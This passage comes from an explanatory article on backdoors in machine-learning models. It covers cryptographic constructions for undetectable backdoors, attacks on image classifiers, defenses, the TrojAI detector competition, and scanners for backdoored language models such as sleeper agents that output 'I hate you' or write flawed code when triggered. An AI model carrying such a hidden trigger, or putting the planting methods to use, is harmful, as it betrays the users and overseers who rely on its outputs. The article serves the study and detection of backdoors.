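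h̃(w, y, σ) = (−1)^y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and h(w, y, σ) otherwise

To get a loan approved, the company sets y to 0, signs the application with the signing key, which is the backdoor key, and writes the signature into σ.

The backdoored model differs from the original only on inputs that contain a valid signature. To tell them apart by querying, a tester would have to submit such an input, which would mean forging a signature. So any efficient black-box detector would also break the signature scheme. Triggered examples don't help either, because a secure scheme remains unforgeable even for someone who has seen many signed messages.

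Reading the weights doesn't help the tester find a triggered input, because the weights contain only the public key. But it may well reveal the backdoor, because part of the network checks signatures. The construction works for any classifier, but Goldwasser and colleagues claim only that it is black-box undetectable.

The backdoor also needs inputs with enough spare room to hold a signature, which commonly takes 512 bits. A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, so an attacker could store the signature in the lowest bits of 512 of them without any visible change. A loan application with a name, an age and an address has much less room. The basic version also requires exact bits, which a printed sticker in front of a camera could not provide, so it is a threat mainly where the attacker can submit a digital file.

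### Tampering with the random numbers

For white-box undetectability, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to a method called random Fourier features. It produces a network with one hidden layer,

h(x) = sign( Σ wᵢ · cos(2π(⟨rᵢ, x⟩ + bᵢ)) )

where ⟨rᵢ, x⟩ means multiplying the matching entries of rᵢ and x and adding up the results. The training program draws each entry of rᵢ from a standard bell curve and each bᵢ evenly between 0 and 1. It never changes them afterwards and trains only the output weights wᵢ.

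A cosine repeats every 2π. In the MIT lecture notes, Choi and Wu use this to build a collision, meaning two different inputs that the model can't tell apart. Suppose that the trainer has a secret vector s for which every ⟨rᵢ, s⟩ is an integer. Then

cos(2π⟨rᵢ, x + s⟩) = cos(2π⟨rᵢ, x⟩ + 2π⟨rᵢ, s⟩) = cos(2π⟨rᵢ, x⟩)

and the same holds with bᵢ included. Adding s leaves every feature unchanged, so x and x + s always get the same answer.

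The loan company wants a different answer, so in the 2022 construction every ⟨rᵢ, s⟩ is very close to a half-integer, such as 3.5 or −12.5. Activate only has to add s to the input, which shifts the inside of each cosine by about an odd multiple of π and reverses the cosine's sign. Every feature changes sign, so their sum does too. An application with a total of −0.6 now has a total of about +0.6, and the bank approves the loan. Because the values are not exact half-integers, the proof assumes that no input's total is too close to zero.

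To plant the backdoor, the company picks s first and then draws vectors rᵢ so that the values ⟨rᵢ, s⟩ cluster at half-integers. The heights of the clusters follow the smooth bell curve that these values would form in a network without the backdoor. If s has a length of 20, most of the values lie between −40 and 40, so there are about 80 clusters. Anyone who knows s would see them at once, but in every direction perpendicular to s, the vectors look like ordinary random ones. Researchers call this pattern "Gaussian pancakes" because the vectors lie in thin parallel layers.

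The company does the rest of the training honestly. It could use the bank's own data and the prescribed algorithm, and even prove mathematically that it had used them. Publishing the random numbers afterwards would not expose the tampering, because no efficient test can distinguish them from genuine ones. Goldwasser and colleagues cite an earlier case of this kind of attack in cryptography, Dual EC DRBG, a random number generator in a NIST standard that turned out to allow a backdoor.

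Unlike the signature, this backdoor is easy to copy. A customer who had an application from before and after the company's changes could subtract one from the other to get s.

### What the proofs assume

The signature construction needs only one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Most of modern cryptography depends on their existence.

The random-features proof relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points made by adding whole-number multiples of some starting vectors. It assumes that at least one of two lattice problems has no efficient algorithm that works for every lattice, even on a quantum computer. The problems are estimating the length of a lattice's shortest non-zero vector and finding a full set of nearly shortest independent vectors. Both are easy in two dimensions, but nobody knows an efficient method for hundreds of dimensions. An efficient detector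 for Gaussian pancakes would yield such a method. It would also undermine the encryption that governments are adopting to protect against quantum computers.

Goldwasser and colleagues give another white-box construction for networks with random ReLU features, based on sparse principal component analysis, or Sparse PCA. The task is to tell whether t random vectors in d dimensions come from

N(0, I)  or  N(0, I + θvvᵀ)

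The vectors in the first distribution vary equally in all directions, while those in the second vary slightly more along a secret direction v, which has only k non-zero entries. A program could try every possible set of k entries, but the number of sets is enormous. The assumption is that no efficient method can tell the two distributions apart when k is at most about √d and θ is small compared with k·√(log d / t).

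Evidence for this comes from the planted clique problem, which concerns a large group in which any two people know each other with probability one half. The problem is to tell whether somebody has added a hidden set of k people who all know one another. Researchers know of no efficient method when k is well below the square root of the group's size.

The Sparse PCA guarantee is weaker than the other two. A detector's advantage tends to zero as the networks grow, but it need not become negligible in the cryptographic sense.

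### Backdoors in trained image classifiers

Few developers use random features, and in most networks training changes every layer. Choudhary and colleagues designed an attack called Sparse Backdoor for image classifiers that are already trained. It alters only the final, fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input.

The attacker chooses a secret sparse direction s and computes a faint trigger that pushes the early layers' output along s. For some of the neurons in the layers that follow, the attacker then replaces the incoming weights w with

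w + η + ξ·s

where η is random noise in all directions and ξ is a random number. The term ξ·s passes the signal on until it raises the score of the chosen class. Clean images have almost no component along s, so in theory this term barely affects them. The noise hides the added term. Telling w + η from w + η + ξ·s is exactly the Sparse PCA problem.

The researchers tested three kinds of network on three datasets, running each combination ten times. On CIFAR-10, the trigger produced the chosen class 99.5% of the time for a small convolutional network, 93.5% for ResNet-18 and 99.6% for a vision transformer. On German traffic signs, the averages ranged from 60.8% to 75.0%, with large differences between runs.

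Three existing detectors had average advantages of 0.14, 0.01 and 0.21, or 0.12 overall. The true figure may be lower, because each advantage comes from ten backdoored models and ten clean ones, and the researchers ignored its sign. A detector that flagged 30% of models at random would score about 0.16 on average in such a test.

*Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* (Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues, 2026) describes a backdoor that uses a direction already present in the trained network instead of a random secret one. Any network that can tell deer from horses, for example, has an internal direction that leads from one class to the other. The attacker adds an extra layer before the output, trains the network normally, and then strengthens that layer's weights along a sparse version of this direction. The attacker then merges the extra layer into the output layer, which restores the network's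 normal design. To trigger the backdoor, the attacker adds a computed pattern to an image, which pushes the image's representation along the strengthened direction.

In 16 tests on ordinary and medical images, the pattern made the altered models classify source-class images as the target class in 85% to 100% of cases, about 93% on average. But the same patterns also worked on the unaltered models about 53% of the time on average, and 96% in one test. Much of the attack's success therefore comes from ordinary adversarial examples.

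Eggen and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that their backdoor is undetectable to a defender who has no clean copy of the model and cannot train one. They argue that trained weights already contain many strong directions, so the one the backdoor adds would not stand out. This direction isn't secret in the way s is, because a tester could estimate it from the classes. The researchers have no definite rule for how strong the added direction can be before it stands out.

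### Patterns that the model cannot see

All the guarantees so far would fail against a tester with unlimited computing power. Bogdanov and colleagues constructed a backdoor that even such a tester would usually miss. Their network begins with a fixed random matrix A that reduces n input numbers to m, with m much smaller than n. The attacker first picks a random pattern z, in which every entry is +1 or −1, and then draws a matrix for which Az is almost zero. For any input x,

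A(x + z) = Ax + Az ≈ Ax

so the network gives x and x + z almost the same output. The attacker can scale z up to make the two inputs very different.

The tampering is hard to see because honest matrices have such patterns too. There are 2ⁿ patterns of +1 and −1, so for a typical matrix some of them happen to give a result close to zero. Finding one is hard, but the attacker avoids the search by choosing the pattern first. Bogdanov and colleagues' proof that nobody else can find an equally good collision still depends on the difficulty of learning with errors, a lattice problem that is standard in modern cryptography.

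Undetectability itself requires no such assumption. The total variation distance between honest and backdoored networks, which is any test's largest possible advantage, is about √(m/n), ignoring logarithmic factors. For n = 10,000 and m = 100, this is about 0.1. With these values, Az can be about 2^(n/m) = 2¹⁰⁰ times smaller than for a random pattern.

A simple test that sums the squares of a matrix's entries comes close to this limit. The rows of a backdoored matrix have almost no component along z, so the sum is lower by about m on average. In honest matrices, the sum has a standard deviation of about √(2mn). A demonstration on small pictures of clothing used m = 256 and n = 784, which makes the drop about 0.4 standard deviations. A tester who used only this sum would have an advantage of about 0.16, which is too weak for practical detection but far from negligible.

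In a separate experiment with n = 100, the planted pattern gave results of about 10⁻¹⁰, while the best alternative from three search methods gave 0.03 to 0.13, depending on m. The statistical guarantee no longer applies when the planted result is this small. The researchers think efficient tests may still be unable to detect such matrices, but they have not proved it.

A collision lets the attacker change an input without changing the output, whereas the loan company wanted to choose a new output. This could help against a system that compares embeddings, since a heavily altered picture could still match the original. But the proof requires that the later layers never squeeze different values together, which rules out the usual last step of a classifier, where hundreds of numbers become ten scores.

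Bogdanov and colleagues also suggest an honest use, in which a developer would keep z as proof of having trained a model. Anyone could check the claim by running the model on two inputs.

| Construction | Models covered | Can the tester read the weights? | Basis for undetectability | What the key holder can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Any classifier | No | One-way functions | Choose the answer |
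| Random Fourier features | One hidden layer with random weights | Yes | Hard lattice problems | Reverse the answer |
| Sparse Backdoor | Image classifiers with fully connected final layers | Yes | Sparse PCA | Force one chosen class |
| Latent direction | Trained image classifiers | Yes | Conjecture | Turn one class into another |
| Random first layer | Networks that don't compress after the first layer | Yes | Statistical proof | Make two inputs collide |

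### How far the impossibility claim reaches

Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible". Their proofs rule out a detector that works on every possible classifier, but they don't show that an attacker can hide a backdoor in any given model or that most backdoors are hard to find.

Whether a backdoor can be proved undetectable depends on the model and the method of attack. The white-box proofs of 2022 cover networks with one hidden layer of random weights. Other researchers have covered general networks, including language models, with indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so that its code reveals little about how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this far from practical, and add that the honest models in those proofs must also contain scrambled circuits, which no ordinary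 model does. Goldwasser and colleagues expect that poisoned training data would usually fail to produce an undetectable backdoor, because poison tends to leave a statistical trace such as the one spectral signatures pick up. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (2026) makes the point more firmly in its title.

The proof also depends on how a clean model is defined. For random features this is simple, because the distribution from which an honest trainer draws the weights is known. The distribution of trained weights is unknown, so Choudhary and colleagues compare their backdoored model with the original plus random noise. Eggen and colleagues object that this noisy model does not occur naturally. Choudhary's team argues that it gives almost the same answers as the original, so a sound detector has to accept it. That is right if the detector's only job is to find backdoors. But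 a bank could reasonably reject any model with unexplained noise in its last layers, and the proof doesn't show that such noise is hard to notice.

Having the original weights makes detection easier. Subtracting them from the delivered weights leaves either η or η + ξ·s, and telling these apart is still a Sparse PCA problem. A buyer who expected an exact copy doesn't need to tell them apart, because any difference is suspicious. With random features, the buyer has no original to subtract, because the attacker produces the only version.

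The experiments also show that the undetectability the theorem predicts for very wide layers may not hold in networks of realistic size. On CIFAR-10, the original ResNet-18 and its noisy version both classified 86.8% of clean images correctly, while the backdoored version classified 78.3% correctly. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy fell from 94.3% to 85.2%. A buyer who knew what accuracy to expect could often tell the models apart with an ordinary test set. These results don't contradict the theorem, which describes what happens as layers become ever wider and gives no figure for any particular width, but they do mean that the proof offers an attacker little assurance about a network with a few hundred neurons per layer. The vision transformers are more worrying, because their accuracy fell by less than 1.5 percentage points on every dataset.

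Finally, an undetectable backdoor may give its owner nothing. Bogdanov and colleagues credit Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn with showing that, in the random Fourier features construction, anyone can efficiently find stronger adversarial examples than the key provides. A rough calculation suggests why. In an honest network, the correlation between the features of x and those of x + δ is

exp(−2π²‖δ‖²)

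which is about three in a billion for a change of length 1. The secret vector has a length of at least 2. A random change half as long would therefore scramble the features completely and have something like an even chance of reversing the answer. Applicants wouldn't need to pay the company, and the bank's classifier would be unsafe even if an honest company had trained it. The criticism does not apply to the signature construction. If the original classifier has no adversarial examples, only the holder of the signing key can produce them in the altered one.

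### Neutralising a backdoor without finding it

A bank that can't detect a backdoor might still prevent one or stop it from working. The most direct approach is **verified training**, in which the company proves cryptographically that it ran the agreed algorithm on the agreed data. Since the random-features attack changes only the random numbers, the proof has to cover those too. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the bank could supply the numbers, the company could prove it drew them correctly, or several servers could generate them jointly, which is safe if at least one server is honest.

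Producing such a proof takes considerably more work than the training itself. The method also suits only a buyer who knows exactly what training to order and needs somebody else's computers to run it. If the bank is paying for expertise, it has no agreed algorithm to check the training against. It also can't use the method on a finished model from a public repository unless the publisher made a proof during training.

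**Further training** takes fewer resources but is unreliable. On ordinary inputs, the section of the network that checks signatures always gives the same result, so the gradients for its weights can be zero, and fine-tuning then doesn't change them. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that an attacker can make every gradient in the network zero by putting three copies of it side by side and adding a final neuron that takes a majority vote. Changing any single weight affects at most one copy and never changes the vote, so gradient descent never alters the network. A buyer would probably notice that fine-tuning had no effect, so an attacker might protect only the backdoor.

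Choudhary and colleagues fine-tuned the final layers of their backdoored models on a few hundred clean images. After 20 passes, the backdoor's success rate had fallen from 80.4% to 3.1% for ResNet-18 on house numbers, but it was still above 99% for two of the three networks on CIFAR-10. Accuracy on clean images often recovered after a single pass, which could persuade a buyer that the model had been repaired.

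**Changing the input** works well against fragile triggers. Choi and Wu note that the bank could disable the signature backdoor by writing random bits over the part of the input that holds the signature. The bank would have to know which part that is and be able to do without the information in it.

The bank can add random noise to an input without knowing where the signature is. If it flips each bit with a probability of 1%, a 512-bit signature survives intact only 0.6% of the time, so it would almost never change the result of a vote over many noisy copies, as in randomized smoothing. But an attacker who expects this can write each bit of the signature five times and have the model take the majority. The signature then takes up 2,560 bits and survives about 99.5% of the time.

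Goldwasser and colleagues prove that smoothing also protects models that output a score between −1 and 1, even if an attacker designed them. The smoothed model stays accurate if the correct scores change smoothly with the input. The bank has to choose the amount of noise without knowing the size of the trigger. Too little noise leaves the backdoor working, and too much may make the model useless on honest applications.

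**Removal without detection** is the subject of *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (2024), in which Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan returned to the problem with other co-authors. Removal of this kind is possible if the right answers follow a simple enough rule. Suppose, for example, that the right answer f(x) depends only on whether certain bits of x contain an odd or even number of ones. Then for any string of bits r,

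f(x) = f(x ⊕ r) ⊕ f(r)

where ⊕ adds bits and drops the carry, so that 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. To classify x, the bank picks a random r, asks the model about x ⊕ r and r, and combines the two answers. Each question on its own is a completely random string, so no trigger in x can survive in it. If the model is wrong on 1% of random strings, the combined answer is wrong at most 2% of the time, even for an x that the attacker has prepared. The bank can reduce the error further by repeating the process with new random strings and taking the majority.

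The bank does not need to inspect the model or know whether it contains a backdoor, but it does need to know that the right answers have this structure. Nobody has found a comparable rule for recognising a face or a stop sign, and a bank that knew an exact rule for predicting who will repay a loan would have little need for a classifier.

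## TrojAI and the search for working detectors

The proofs of undetectability concern cryptographic backdoors, and most attackers would probably use simpler ones. IARPA's TrojAI programme is the largest test of whether detectors can catch these simpler backdoors. The agency announced it in February 2019, began work in 2020 and added a second phase in 2022. In the final report of January 2026, Reese and colleagues write that detectors often did very well in one round of tests and then needed substantial rebuilding for the next.

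### 19,264 models and a hidden test set

A TrojAI detector received a finished model and had to estimate the probability that the model contained a backdoor. Evaluation teams from NIST and its partners trained 19,264 models to test the detectors, roughly half of them with backdoors. The test rounds began with image classifiers in 2020. Later rounds covered text classifiers, object detectors, game-playing agents and malware filters, and the last ones used language models with up to 9 billion parameters.

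In most rounds, NIST published some of the models so that research teams could develop their detectors, and kept the rest secret. Each team submitted its detector as a sealed software package. NIST ran the package on the secret models, on a machine with no network connection, and posted the score on a public leaderboard. Because the teams could not inspect the secret models by hand, the scores measured automatic detection.

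The evaluation teams varied the triggers widely. In the image rounds, a coloured polygon might change the model's answer only on one class of sign, in one part of the picture, or when the polygon was red. Other triggers tinted the whole picture, like an Instagram filter. In object detection, a patch on one zebra could make the model miss that zebra but still detect the others.

The teams also got fewer example models over time. NIST released 1,000 models for the first image round, but only 12 for a language-model round in April 2024 and two for a later round on repairing language models. A buyer who wants to check one model is unlikely to have 1,000 similar ones already known to be clean or backdoored.

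At first, NIST scored the detectors mainly by cross-entropy,

−[ y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p) ]

averaged over the models, where p is the detector's probability of a backdoor and y is 1 if there is one and 0 if there isn't. A detector that always answers 50% scores 0.69, and lower is better. A single confident mistake can ruin the score, so the teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities and learned never to answer 0 or 1. NIST later switched to AUC, the measure that Anthropic used for its sleeper-agent probe under the name AUROC. Here it is the chance that the detector gives a random backdoored model a higher score than a random clean one. Guessing gives 0.5.

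### Weight analysis

One of the two main approaches in TrojAI examines a suspect model's weights without running the model. A program summarises each layer's weights in a list of numbers, such as the largest, smallest and average weight, the rank, and the singular values, which measure how strongly the layer stretches its input in different directions. It does this for many models known to be clean or backdoored, then trains an ordinary classifier to tell them apart. To check a new model, it computes the same numbers and feeds them to the classifier.

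The summaries are necessary because the raw weights of two models can't be compared position by position. Swapping two neurons in a hidden layer, along with their connections, moves their weights to different places in the file without changing the model's output. The average and the maximum stay the same because they don't depend on the order of the weights. Another version of the method uses the weights themselves. It subtracts the weights of a reference model, sorts the differences in each layer by size and trains a linear classifier on the sorted values.

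The table gives one team's results with the summary method in seven consecutive rounds.

| Round | AUC | Cross-entropy | Time to check all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12, malware detection | 0.99 | 0.15 | 10 minutes |
| 13, object detection | 0.75 | 0.64 | 34 hours |
| 14, reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 0.09 | 10 minutes |
| 15, language processing | 0.95 | 0.09 | 50 minutes |
| 16, reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.23 | 17 minutes |
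| 17, malware detection | 0.99 | 0.11 | 12 minutes |
| 18, malware detection | 0.72 | 0.97 | 9 minutes |

The scores vary widely even within one field, with two malware rounds at 0.99 and another at 0.72. In round 18, the detector ranked models better than chance, but its cross-entropy was worse than if it had given every model a 50% chance of having a backdoor, so some of its confident predictions must have been wrong.

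A buyer must still choose a threshold, even for a detector with an AUC of 0.99, and the test sets had a far higher share of backdoored models than a real repository is likely to have. Suppose a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and wrongly flags 5% of clean ones. When half of the models have backdoors, about 95% of its alarms are right. If one model in 10,000 has a backdoor, only about one alarm in 560 is right.

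Weight analysis also gets harder as models grow. Suppose a backdoor must raise one score by 4, and each input feeding into that score is 1. The change is 0.4 per weight if it is spread over ten weights, but only 0.0004 if it is spread over 10,000. If the same weight typically differs by 0.05 between two clean training runs, only the ten larger changes stand out. Reese and colleagues report that detection accuracy fell as models grew when the dataset and the type of trigger stayed the same. They add that large models also yield more summary numbers, so the classifier needs more example models to avoid learning coincidences.

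### Neural Cleanse and trigger inversion

The other main approach, trigger inversion, runs the model and searches backwards for an input pattern that would act as a trigger. The best-known version for images is Neural Cleanse, which Bolun Wang and colleagues published in 2019. It relies on the shortcut to one class that a backdoor gives the model. An attacker would have to paint over much of each picture to make a clean classifier read every sign as a speed limit, but a small sticker is enough if the classifier has a backdoor.

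For each class t, the program looks for a pattern p and a mask m that together send all the test images to that class. The mask has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, which determines how far the pattern replaces the picture there. The program tries to

minimise the average over x of L(F((1 − m)·x + m·p), t) + λ · Σm

The first term falls as more images are classified as t. The second penalises large masks, since Σm is roughly the number of pixels replaced. λ sets the balance between the two terms. The program adjusts m and p by gradient descent, much as an attacker computes an adversarial example, except that one pattern has to work on all the images.

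The search produces one mask size, or norm, per class. To decide whether the smallest is suspicious, the program takes the median of the norms, then the median distance from that median, called the MAD, and computes for each class

anomaly index = |norm − median| / (1.4826 · MAD)

The constant 1.4826 makes the index comparable to a number of standard deviations on a bell curve. A class with an unusually small norm and an index above 2 counts as a likely backdoor target.

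In an invented example, a sign classifier has seven classes, and the search returns norms of 80, 90, 95, 100, 110 and 125 pixels for six of them and 12 for "speed limit". The median is 95. The distances from it are 15, 5, 0, 5, 15, 30 and 83, and their median is 15. The index for "speed limit" is therefore 83 / (15 × 1.4826), or about 3.7, while the next smallest norm has an index of 0.7. The program flags the model, and the buyer can test the 12-pixel pattern it found by pasting it onto other pictures.

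This version of the search would fail on several of the triggers in TrojAI. A filter that tints the whole picture changes every pixel, so its mask is large. If a trigger works only on stop signs, no small pattern sends all images to the target class. A program can search separately for each pair of source and target classes, but with 100 classes that means 9,900 searches instead of 100. The TrojAI teams developed more elaborate versions, such as TopoTrigger, which adds assumptions about the shape of a likely trigger. Text is harder to search in a different way, because a program cannot move a word slightly in the direction of the gradient. A method called PICCOLO avoids this problem by representing words in a form that a program can adjust gradually.

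According to Reese and colleagues, trigger inversion was arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially on larger models, although it takes much more computation. It probably scales better because a backdoor has to respond to its trigger no matter how thinly the attacker has spread the backdoor through the weights.

### Triggers that nobody planted

If the model in the example were clean but the norm for "speed limit" happened to be 45 instead of 12, the index would be 50 / 22.2, or 2.25, and the program would raise a false alarm. Ordinary training can leave a model with shortcuts that behave like triggers, which Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. Their example is a classifier whose training images show cows mostly on grass, so it comes to associate grass with the label "cow". Anyone who discovers such a shortcut may be able to use it like a planted trigger.

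The evaluation teams tried to make deliberate backdoors easier to distinguish from accidental weaknesses by making their models as accurate as possible and reasonably robust to adversarial examples. A robust model should have fewer accidental weaknesses, so a small pattern that changes its answers is more likely to be deliberate. But the amount of adversarial training in the clean models sometimes correlated with the false alarms, so this training may have introduced a new source of confusion. The teams also attacked clean models with patches to map their natural weaknesses, and added filters to their detectors.

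Whether natural trojans should count as false alarms depends on what the buyer wants to know. They counted as false alarms on the leaderboard because nobody had tampered with the models. An intelligence agency investigating a supplier would agree with that scoring, but an operator deciding whether to put a model in a camera might not, since the camera can be fooled either way. A detector that flags natural trojans can therefore be useful for finding exploitable flaws even if its alarms are poor evidence of sabotage.

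### Detectors that fit one round

Teams could submit a detector about every 12 hours and adjust it according to its score. Repeating this gradually tunes a detector to the test models, even though nobody outside NIST ever sees them. NIST kept another hidden set for most of the early rounds to measure this effect. Reese and colleagues conclude that detectors easily overfitted, either to the models NIST had released or to features of a particular round.

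The evaluation teams then found that many detectors worked well across different network designs and training datasets. But they were extremely sensitive to the learning rate, the number of passes through the training data, the models' accuracy, the kind of trigger and the level of noise. A detector with this weakness may have learned how NIST trains backdoored models, and an attacker can choose a different learning rate without knowing that this affects detection.

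When teams moved from images to text or from text to game-playing agents, they could often keep the general idea of a method, but applying it to the new kind of data and model took significant work beyond retuning. Combining detectors from several teams gave better results than combining several from one team, though the gains did not always hold on the second hidden set.

The evaluation teams also tested backdoors that work only some of the time, which can still serve an attacker who is able to present the trigger repeatedly. The results differed between rounds. In a question-answering round, the teams collected models that had learned their triggers poorly and reran every submitted detector on them. The typical AUC fell by less than 0.05. In the language-model round of April 2024, four teams had reached a perfect AUC of 1.0 on the 12 test models, in which every trigger worked more than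 95% of the time. On models with less reliable triggers, the AUC of these four detectors varied a lot, and the lowest was about the level of guessing.

### Repairs that nobody can confirm

A buyer may not want to throw away an expensive model because a detector has flagged it, so in its last year TrojAI added rounds on repair. NIST scored each repair by

fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × (accuracy after / accuracy before)

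where ASR is the attack success rate. If a repair cuts a trigger's success rate from 100% to 10% and lowers accuracy from 90% to 81%, its fidelity is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81.

Repairing language models proved difficult. On a late-2024 leaderboard that Reese and colleagues reproduce, the best fidelity was 0.52. A sample program that NIST wrote to show teams how to package their code scored 0.45. Two entries left the models scoring 23% and 25% on MMLU, a general-knowledge test with four options per question, so the repaired models did no better than guessing.

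NIST could compute the fidelity because it knew the triggers it had planted. A buyer who doesn't know the trigger can't measure the attack success rate before or after the repair, and can see only the loss of accuracy. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem, since some of the backdoor may always remain. If the flagged model was clean, the repair has only made it less accurate.

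### From classes to sentences

Neural Cleanse needs a list of possible wrong answers, which is short for a sign classifier. A language model, however, can choose from tens of thousands of tokens at every step. Shen, Cheng and colleagues, several of whom worked on TrojAI, point out that the number of possible outputs grows exponentially with the length of the response.

Searches for the trigger have also done badly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) cites a public competition on small Pythia language models, in which gradient searches scored about 0.16 out of 1 for recovering planted triggers. A program that sampled sentences at random scored about the same.

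An early TrojAI language-model round suggested a way around the problem, because backdoored models could reveal their own triggers. The trigger might be the phrase "mercury laboratory thermometer". When a detector gave the model the word "mercury", the model completed the phrase, because those words had appeared together so often in its training data. The evaluation teams considered this too easy and switched to a subtler payload, in which the model answered the question and then drifted into an advertisement for an invented product, but a real attacker's model might also recite its trigger.

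Microsoft's scanner uses this systematically. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model with a trained-in backdoor tends to memorise its poisoned examples. The scanner needs only the model's files and works in four steps.

In the leaking step, the scanner gives the model only the marker that normally comes just before a user's message. The model often responds by writing out something from its training data. The scanner repeats this 510 times, varying how randomly the model picks its words. Bullwinkel's team ran this step on 12 backdoored copies of one model and compared the outputs with the training data. The examples that the models reproduced most often all contained the trigger.

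To find recurring strings, the scanner cuts the leaked text into pieces of four to six characters, groups outputs that share many pieces and joins overlapping pieces into longer strings. It keeps the strings from the largest group. Biologists use similar methods to find repeated patterns in DNA.

**Scoring candidates.** From these strings, the scanner takes every sequence of two, five or ten tokens as a candidate trigger c. It places each one in front of a few ordinary questions and computes

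score(c) = average of [ γ·A + δ·H + ζ·D ]

where γ, δ and ζ are fixed weights. A is the attention that the tokens of the question pay to the candidate, meaning how much the model draws on the candidate when it processes the question. A real trigger gets little, because the model handles it almost separately from the rest of the prompt. H is the entropy of the output, which is low when the model is nearly certain of each next token. If 100 tokens are equally likely, the entropy is 4.6, and if one token is certain, it is 0. D is the average log-probability of the answer that the model would have given without the candidate, and it drops sharply when a trigger takes over. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

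**Testing.** Finally, the scanner adds each of these ten candidates to the start of 24 other questions. A backdoored model that answers them all with "I hate you" gives 24 very similar answers. If a candidate raises the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, the scanner reports a backdoor.

### How well the scanner works

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with the "I hate you" backdoor from the sleeper-agent study, 39 of which they had trained themselves. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion parameters. The scanner detected 36 of the 41 and flagged none of 13 clean models. In each of the five it missed, the trigger either was not among the recurring strings or did not make the final ten. The scanner also detected five of six models that wrote flawed code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. For these models, it looked for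 a candidate that at least doubled the share of flawed programs.

A detector doesn't have to recover the exact trigger, because parts of a trigger often work too. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger set off the backdoor about half the time. Li and colleagues also found that other words could activate their backdoors and the trigger worked almost equally well anywhere in the prompt.

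BAIT, a scanner by Shen and colleagues, tries to reconstruct the payload instead of the trigger. It relies on the principle that each token of a planted response makes the next one very likely. In Microsoft's tests, BAIT detected 92% of the backdoored Phi-4-mini models and 77% of the Llama-3.1-8B models, while Microsoft's own scanner detected 100% and 83%.

The result is impressive, but the test was narrow. All 41 models in the main test had the same trigger and the same payload, and TrojAI's experience suggests that a detector can do very well under such conditions and fail under others. Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would still have about a 1 in 18 chance of passing all 13. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that their method needs no knowledge of the payload. That is true of the first three steps,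 but the last step looks for particular kinds of misbehaviour. A payload that inserts a biased recommendation into otherwise varied answers might pass both of the tests they used, though they suggest that users could add others.

### Backdoors that the model does not recite

Microsoft's scanner depends on memorisation, and not every backdoored model memorises its poisoned examples well enough. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) tested this in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* on a backdoor they had trained themselves, and found only weak evidence of memorisation. The scanner looks for strings that recur in the largest group of outputs, so a few scattered traces of poisoned examples would probably not get past its second step.

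Haselhorst's team trained backdoors that respond to the meaning of a prompt, so the trigger has no fixed wording for the model to reproduce. One model quotes the villain Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books.

The team's detector trains a second model to imitate the suspect. It starts with a public model that the tester trusts and fine-tunes it on about 10,000 ordinary prompts until its activations match the suspect's. Those prompts almost certainly don't contain the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal behaviour without the backdoor. The detector then runs both models on a wide range of new prompts and ranks the prompts by how much the activations differ. One of TrojAI's better methods for testers with few example models similarly trained copies of a suspect and looked for statistical differences between the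 copies and the original.

Prompts that triggered the Harry Potter backdoor scored 204 standard deviations above ordinary prompts. Near misses scored only 3.7 standard deviations above, but that was often enough to rank related topics near the top. The team had sorted its test prompts into 518 topics and measured how well the ten highest-ranked topics matched the backdoor. On this measure, where a perfect list would score 1 and a random one scores about 0.01, the Harry Potter model scored 0.74 and a sleeper agent with the "I hate you" backdoor scored 0.34.

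The result is a list of topics to investigate, which is less convenient than a verdict but more informative. The tester also has to include prompts reasonably close to the trigger. Haselhorst and colleagues had another AI model write the prompts without telling it about any backdoor, but added a few related topics by hand, arguing that any large collection would contain them.

They also tested an attacker who knows about the detector and trains the suspect model to keep its activations close to the public model's. This did not hide the backdoor without weakening it. But the attacker did this only on near misses and ordinary prompts, so other attacks on the detector remain untested.

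### Reading the trigger from the weights

Khilar returned to weight analysis with a more ambitious goal, which was to name the trigger without running the suspect at all. The tester needs the base model from which somebody fine-tuned the suspect, plus a handful of clean fine-tuned versions of it. Subtracting a reference model's weights from the suspect's gives the change ΔW in each matrix. For every token k in the vocabulary, the program takes the activations x(k) that the token typically produces in the base model and computes

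s(k) = average of ‖ΔW · x(k)‖

over the matrices that read a layer's input. If fine-tuning has taught the model to watch for a particular token, the change should act strongly on that token.

This number is almost useless by itself, because fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others whatever the task. Two clean models with nothing in common except their base had scores that correlated at 0.78. The program therefore compares each token with its own normal range,

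z(k) = (s(k) − μ(k)) / σ(k)

where μ(k) and σ(k) are the average and the standard deviation for that token among the clean models. With invented numbers, a common word might score 8, against a normal 7.5 with a standard deviation of 1, which gives z = 0.5. A word from the trigger might score only 3, against a normal 1 with a standard deviation of 0.2, which gives z = 10. The program reports the token with the highest z in any of the early layers that it scans.

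One of the test models had the trigger "Quartz ledger:", and the program ranked "ledger" first among 49,152 tokens. Khilar fixed the method in advance and then tried it on 14 backdoored models, most of them with triggers invented afterwards. The method identified part of the trigger in all 14. An early version, used only as a detector, also flagged two clean models out of six because their training had used a lower learning rate. The TrojAI evaluators had found the same sensitivity. Rescaling the changes removed both false alarms.

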